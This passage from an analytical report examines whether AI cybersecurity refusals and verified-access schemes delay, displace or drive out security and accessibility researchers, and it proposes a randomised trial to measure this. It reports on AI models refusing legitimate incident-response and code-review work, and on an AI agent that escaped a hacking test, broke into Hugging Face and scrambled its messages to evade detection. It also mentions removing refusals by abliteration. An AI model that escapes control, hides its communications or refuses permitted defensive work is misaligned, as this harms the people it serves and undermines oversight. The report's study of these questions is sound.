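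CAPTCHAs often have an audio version for blind people, but one of Oommen and Sharma's participants reported that the audio didn't work. If Rui met a CAPTCHA like that, he might ask an agent to solve it. A ticket tout with a thousand agents would make the same request. If a developer trained its agent to refuse such requests, it would stop both the tout and Rui, unless Rui could find a sighted person to help.

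The developer could instead let the model solve an occasional puzzle for a signed-in user but block large numbers of them. This would help Rui but not someone who tests accessibility on a large scale. Suppose a researcher wants an agent to try booking an appointment on 500 hospital websites, using only the keyboard. Her traffic would look a lot like the tout's, and a website could block her even if the AI developer didn't. She could ask each hospital for permission, but the hospitals with the worst websites might be the least likely to agree, which would make hospital websites seem more accessible than they are.

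Rui and the researcher are hypothetical, but some blind people have trouble with agents simply because of product faults. *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA*, a forum post by a paying customer, reports that the customer could not reach ChatGPT's Agent Mode and other features with a screen reader. This is one user's report, and it describes a product fault rather than a release restriction, so OpenAI could fix it without weakening any safeguard.

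### Access for accessibility researchers

Neither security programme lists accessibility research as a purpose, but Rui can still apply as a defender because he analyses malware. An accessibility researcher who wants to try a screen reader with an unreleased model would need something more like the Be My Eyes partnership. Some developers' general research programmes might also help, if they accept the project.

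The developers' published figures don't show how many accessibility researchers they have refused, but the missing numbers aren't evidence of exclusion. Many accessibility researchers study ordinary public products and never need verified access, and some disabled applicants may have passed every check without trouble.

OpenAI and Anthropic could let applicants say, if they wished, that a disability had made a step difficult. This wouldn't reach people who gave up before applying, so the companies could also pay disabled testers to go through the whole process. Zeidieh and Sharevski needed only ten people to discover that screen-reader commands could ruin the setup of a key.

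## Whether researchers leave in practice

Restrictions have interrupted defensive work, and some researchers have switched models as a result. There is much less evidence that researchers drop projects, and those who complained publicly were still doing security work at the time. Nearly all of them were using a model as a tool rather than testing the model itself.

News reports can make switching models sound like leaving. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes researchers moving from American models to open ones, but its headline says OpenAI and Anthropic are making researchers flee.

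Suppose a classifier blocks Joana's exploit. She might finish the work a day late, or finish it with another model. She might also give up on the hospital library and look for bugs elsewhere, or leave security for an unrelated job.

The more serious outcomes, such as researchers leaving the field, are also harder to observe. A company that switches AI models during an emergency may publish an account of it, but a bug hunter who becomes a web designer has little reason to write about the change.

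### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face is a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into its systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials, and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's responders wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack, list the credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

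Hugging Face's incident responders first tried commercially hosted frontier models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, which the providers' safeguards blocked. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers.

The responders needed help reading the agent's messages, which it had split up, scrambled and compressed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets, and that the responders used GLM-5.2 to undo the scrambling. Without that step, they could have missed most of the credentials they had to replace.

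Hugging Face's account is the best evidence of researchers switching models, because the company described the switch within days and the refusals came before it. It called confidentiality a "second benefit" because no attacker data or credentials left its systems. But confidentiality can't have been its main reason for switching, since the team had already tried to send the logs to outside providers.

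Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was sharing feedback with the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter, saying that responders can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue's business depends on open models, so he had a commercial reason to draw attention to the episode.

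On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability, separate from the outside tests that went wrong the same month. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking, so the attacking models worked without the kind of safeguard that stopped the responders.

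OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its verified-access programme, so a company that had abandoned restricted models during an emergency could soon use one with fewer restrictions. This suggests that Hugging Face didn't leave permanently, although membership doesn't show how much it uses OpenAI's models. The case is also unusual because OpenAI had just attacked Hugging Face.

### Which models refused

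Hugging Face's disclosure does not name a provider, and later accounts disagree. In a Reuters report of 22 July, Soni and Singh mention only "leading U.S. AI models". OODA Loop's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* summarises the story but adds that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic refused. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) blames a third American company without naming it.

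The evidence points most clearly to Anthropic. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the team had tried several models, including Fable 5, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) names Fable 5 and Opus. Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. noze reports that it also names Claude Opus and Fable, and complains that their safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

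Under the categories Anthropic published that month, Fable 5's classifiers should have allowed incident response and malware reverse-engineering, so these blocks look like false positives. OpenAI's models may also have refused, but OODA Loop's summary is weak evidence of that.

### How much time the switch cost

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, wrote in August that the change of model "delayed their response", but gave no evidence for this. *Refused at the Worst Moment*, a blog post by the security vendor Zenity, also claims that the refusals slowed the responders down.

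The team almost certainly lost some time, because it tried one set of models without success and had to start again with another. The delay was probably short, since the agent's last recorded action was on 13 July and by 16 July Hugging Face was already describing what it had learned with GLM-5.2. The company wrote that AI had let it do in hours what would usually take days, but that compares AI with the usual way of working and doesn't show whether a hosted model would have been faster.

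Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared. As Talos points out, hosting open-weight models is its business, so it could switch to one at short notice. A hospital with one IT manager might have had to read the logs by hand.

### Other researchers' responses to refusals

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes how refusals interrupted a routine security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI assistant. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and co-founder of the online course company Coursera, had recently released OpenWorker with Rohit Prsad. His team first used Claude Code with Fable 5, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. One stopped early, and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. The team completed the review with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

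This is good evidence that Ng's team switched models, but weaker evidence that it had to. Ng doesn't report trying the less capable model or applying for verified access. He also had an interest in the outcome, because the team ran the open models inside OpenWorker, the product he was promoting. He had already argued in *When guardrails go wrong* that open-weight models make AI safer.

Anthropic has since relaxed the rule that probably affected Ng. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, so the same review might now be allowed.

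Some people still have trouble repairing their own software. ./techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026) described asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product the blogger works on. Claude Code found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped it. The blogger looked at the requirements for verified access and objected to the wait, the data retention, the request for a passport or ID, and the chance of being rejected anyway.

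A competent engineer can make a one-line fix by hand, so the block probably caused only a delay. But the post also shows how the application itself can discourage people.

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, has stayed on Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, instead of changing supplier. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, he says he still uses it because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploits. He misses out on whatever the newer models do better, and he may have to switch anyway if Anthropic retires Opus 4.6.

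SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. His claim is second-hand, so it adds little to the accounts of people who were refused themselves.

### Refusals and secrecy

TechCrunch interviewed several professional bug finders in July 2026. Their answers, as reported in the Russian-language article *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), suggest that researchers use local models for at least two reasons.

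One reason to leave is that models refuse security tasks. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open models such as GLM. This is an informed opinion about other people's choices, so it's weaker evidence than Ng's account of his own. An employee of a smartphone component maker complained that the model stops as soon as it recognises a security task, which makes it almost useless for a full search for bugs. Antipov doesn't report that this person gave up the search.

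Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, said it's hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. This supports giving researchers more help with exploits, but it isn't evidence that NCC Group's staff switched models.

The other reason is secrecy. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, said his colleagues use the leading cloud models mainly for reverse-engineering. They prefer to find bugs and write exploits with local systems so the material stays inside the company. An unpublished flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so Crowdfense would presumably keep it off other companies' computers even if no model ever refused a request.

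Mari DeGrazia teaches a course on local models for the security training organisation SANS. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, she recommends local models for keeping data private, cutting the cost of processing large amounts of it, and avoiding commercial restrictions. She doesn't advise investigators to use only local models.

The order of events can help separate these motives. Hugging Face and Ng's team both tried hosted models first and changed after refusals, whereas Crowdfense chooses where to work based on how sensitive the task is. The motives are harder to separate for Joana, because Anthropic would relax some restrictions for her only if she let it keep her data. If she chose a local model to avoid that, both the refusals and Anthropic's condition would have influenced her.

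Some of the researchers interviewed didn't want to leave. They didn't consider the safeguards a serious obstacle, because they use AI to explain unfamiliar code or write supporting tools and look for the vulnerabilities themselves.

### Dropped projects and departures

The clearest example of dropped work comes from research on the models themselves. The jailbreak researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment after repeated account suspensions, but still published the rest of the study. The informal reports that Longpre and colleagues collected may also include dropped projects.

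The table sorts the main cases by what happened.

| Case | Outcome | Main reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Changed model, with some delay | Refusals | Strong for the change, weak for the length of the delay |
| Ng's team | Changed model | Refusals | Good, though Ng promotes open models |
| Krell | Stayed on an older model | Refusals | Fair; one person's statement |
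| ./techtipsy | Delay | Refusal, then the terms for applying | Fair; one person's account |
| Thompson | Other researchers change model | Refusals | Weak; an opinion about a trend |
| Crowdfense | Keeps sensitive work on local models | Secrecy | Good, but says little about refusals |
| Ernie researchers | Dropped part of a project | Account suspensions | Good, but concerns tests of a model |

Nobody in the table left the field, but this is only weak evidence that departures are rare. Most of these people have an audience, an employer or a product to promote, and they could afford an alternative. A student who gave up bug hunting after repeated refusals from a model would probably never speak to a reporter.

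### Surveys, usage figures and credits

Larger numbers could give a more representative picture, but the ones below don't measure departures either.

SecurityBrief US reports an NCC Group figure that 70% of security researchers use AI tools in their daily work. This suggests that restrictions haven't kept most of them away from AI. But the figure leaves out people who have stopped doing security research, and a researcher who switched from Claude to GLM would still count as an AI user.

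Usage of open models has also grown. Soni and Singh report that GLM-5.2 rose rapidly in the usage charts on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. It was cheaper than its American rivals and nearly as good at coding, so most of its new users may never have asked a security question. The charts also exclude people who run the model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did.

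The verified-access programmes have grown to thousands of members, some of whom were admitted almost immediately. Many defenders evidently still want the restricted models. But membership figures don't measure how many others gave up, because a programme could gain 1,000 members in the same month that 200 researchers stop trying to join.

Researchers also continue to do important defensive work with models from companies that restrict them. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. This is good evidence that safeguards haven't made those models useless for defence, but other researchers may still have abandoned similar audits.

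Public credits for vulnerabilities sometimes include the finder's employer, so they might show whether independent researchers are finding fewer flaws than before. For example, Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to one set of release notes that credits OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws in Artifactory, the software through which OpenAI's models had escaped.

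A study that uses credits for finding flaws to measure whether independent researchers are leaving would have to look at the number of flaws they find as well as their share. Suppose independent researchers find 400 of the 1,000 flaws credited in one year, and 420 of 3,000 in the next. Their share falls from 40% to 14%, although they found more, because large companies with better models found far more than before. An independent researcher who took a job at a security firm and published under its name would also appear from the credits to have stopped.

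### What changing model costs

By mid-2026, researchers lost fairly little capability by moving to an open model. Forlini cites a comparison that put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic passes blocked requests on Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, so a researcher whose requests are blocked may lose little by switching to a model of that standard. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compares with the American models.

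Talos concludes that defenders increasingly put up with restrictions without getting a more capable model in return. This conclusion is more convincing when applied to people using the public models than to approved users. Joana, for example, would give up more by choosing an open model if she had already qualified for Mythos 5.2.

Hardware may be a bigger problem for a freelancer. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one person worried that defenders without a powerful server would be helpless. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of analysis, though that is still a lot of equipment for a freelancer.

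A large company can afford the machines but may not get them in time. Talos warns that buying graphics processors can take months, and that few security teams employ people who know how to run a large model. It suggests several ways round this:

- A team can rent computers from a hosting company that adds no refusals of its own. Dedicated machines are often scarce, and shared ones can bring back both the safeguards and the worries about privacy.
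- A team can keep a leading commercial model for most work and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model it controls. It then has to maintain two systems and make sure both interpret a request the same way.
- Organisations in one industry can pay for a shared model. They would have to agree on rules for using it, and might all need it at once during a widespread attack.

Renting by the hour would probably suit Joana best, provided she trusts the hosting company with the flaw. Z.ai also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The hospital library's maintainers could use that service, but it wouldn't give Joana a model to work with.

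Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, advises security teams to test an open-weight model before an attack rather than rely on an exception process as their fallback. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the Hugging Face incident and admits to some bias in its favour. Still, the advice makes sense for anyone whose application for an exception might take longer than the attack.

Open-weight developers can restrict their models too. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so a researcher who upgraded still gained much more capability than Moonshot had removed.

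This kind of restriction works differently from a classifier. A user who has downloaded a model can sometimes remove its refusals, a process called abliteration, but that can't add knowledge the model never learned. To add it, she would have to train the model on attack material herself. So would an attacker, and a well-funded criminal group might find that easier than Joana would.

Governments could also make open models harder to get. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, but argues that banning them would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. In Portugal, Joana could keep using a copy she had already downloaded, but she might have trouble finding the next version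 if American websites had to remove it.

### A study that could settle the question

Some useful research could start with past events. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* describes how Fable 5 went offline soon after its launch in June 2026. Researchers could compare people who had started using Fable with similar people who used other models, before and during the shutdown. This might show whether work was delayed or people switched models, but it would be much worse at detecting departures, because Fable had been public for only three days and was back within three weeks.

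A student competition like the one Campbell and colleagues took their prompts from would be a good place to measure how much safeguards delay defenders. The organisers could give half the teams a model with its usual safeguards and the other half the same model with fewer, then time how long each team takes to remove an attacker. The competition would last only a few days, so it couldn't show whether anyone gives up security work.

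A developer and an independent university team could measure all four outcomes by running a randomised trial with 3,000 independent security researchers. The university team would recruit them through public vulnerability credits, bug bounty sites and training courses. Recruiting only people who had applied for verified access would miss those the application had put off.

The developer would offer verified access to a random half of the researchers straight away. The other half, the comparison group, would keep the public models with the usual safeguards and get the same offer a year later. In the meantime, they could still apply in the ordinary way or use open models. Because the early offers are random, the two groups should start out with similar skills and motivation.

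Everyone would have to pass the normal checks before getting access, but the university would compare the full groups, including people who failed the checks or refused to hand over a passport. Otherwise it would compare only the people most willing and able to get through the process with everyone in the other group. It should also recruit disabled researchers and record which steps they couldn't complete.

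| Outcome | What to measure | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Days from finding a possible flaw to reporting it | Dated project records and reports to maintainers |
| Change of model | Share of projects that participants finish with a different model | Monthly questions, plus usage logs if participants agree |
| Dropped project | Share of projects that participants abandon, and why | A private list of projects that participants register at the start |
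| Leaving the field | Share of people no longer doing any security work after a year | Interviews, checked against credits and bounty payments |

The monthly questions should ask separately about refusals, secrecy, cost and ability, to distinguish someone like Ng from someone like Stagno. Participants could describe a project as "open-source medical software" without identifying the flaw. The university would also have to pay people to answer even after they stopped doing research, since those who ignore its emails may be the ones who left.

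Departures determine how large the trial has to be. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly:

7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of each group that have the outcome. If 40% of the comparison group change models but only 25% of those with the early offer do, about 150 people in each group are enough. If 10% of the comparison group and 7% of those with the early offer leave the field, about 1,350 people are needed in each group. A trial of 3,000 would therefore leave some room for people who stop responding.

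The university would also need to count how many requests the safeguards still blocked after approval. If approval removed most of the blocks and the two groups still left security work at the same rate, that would be good evidence that refusals weren't driving people out. But if approved researchers got almost as many refusals as before, as OpenAI's Blue users did with advanced requests, equal rates would mostly show that approval made little difference.
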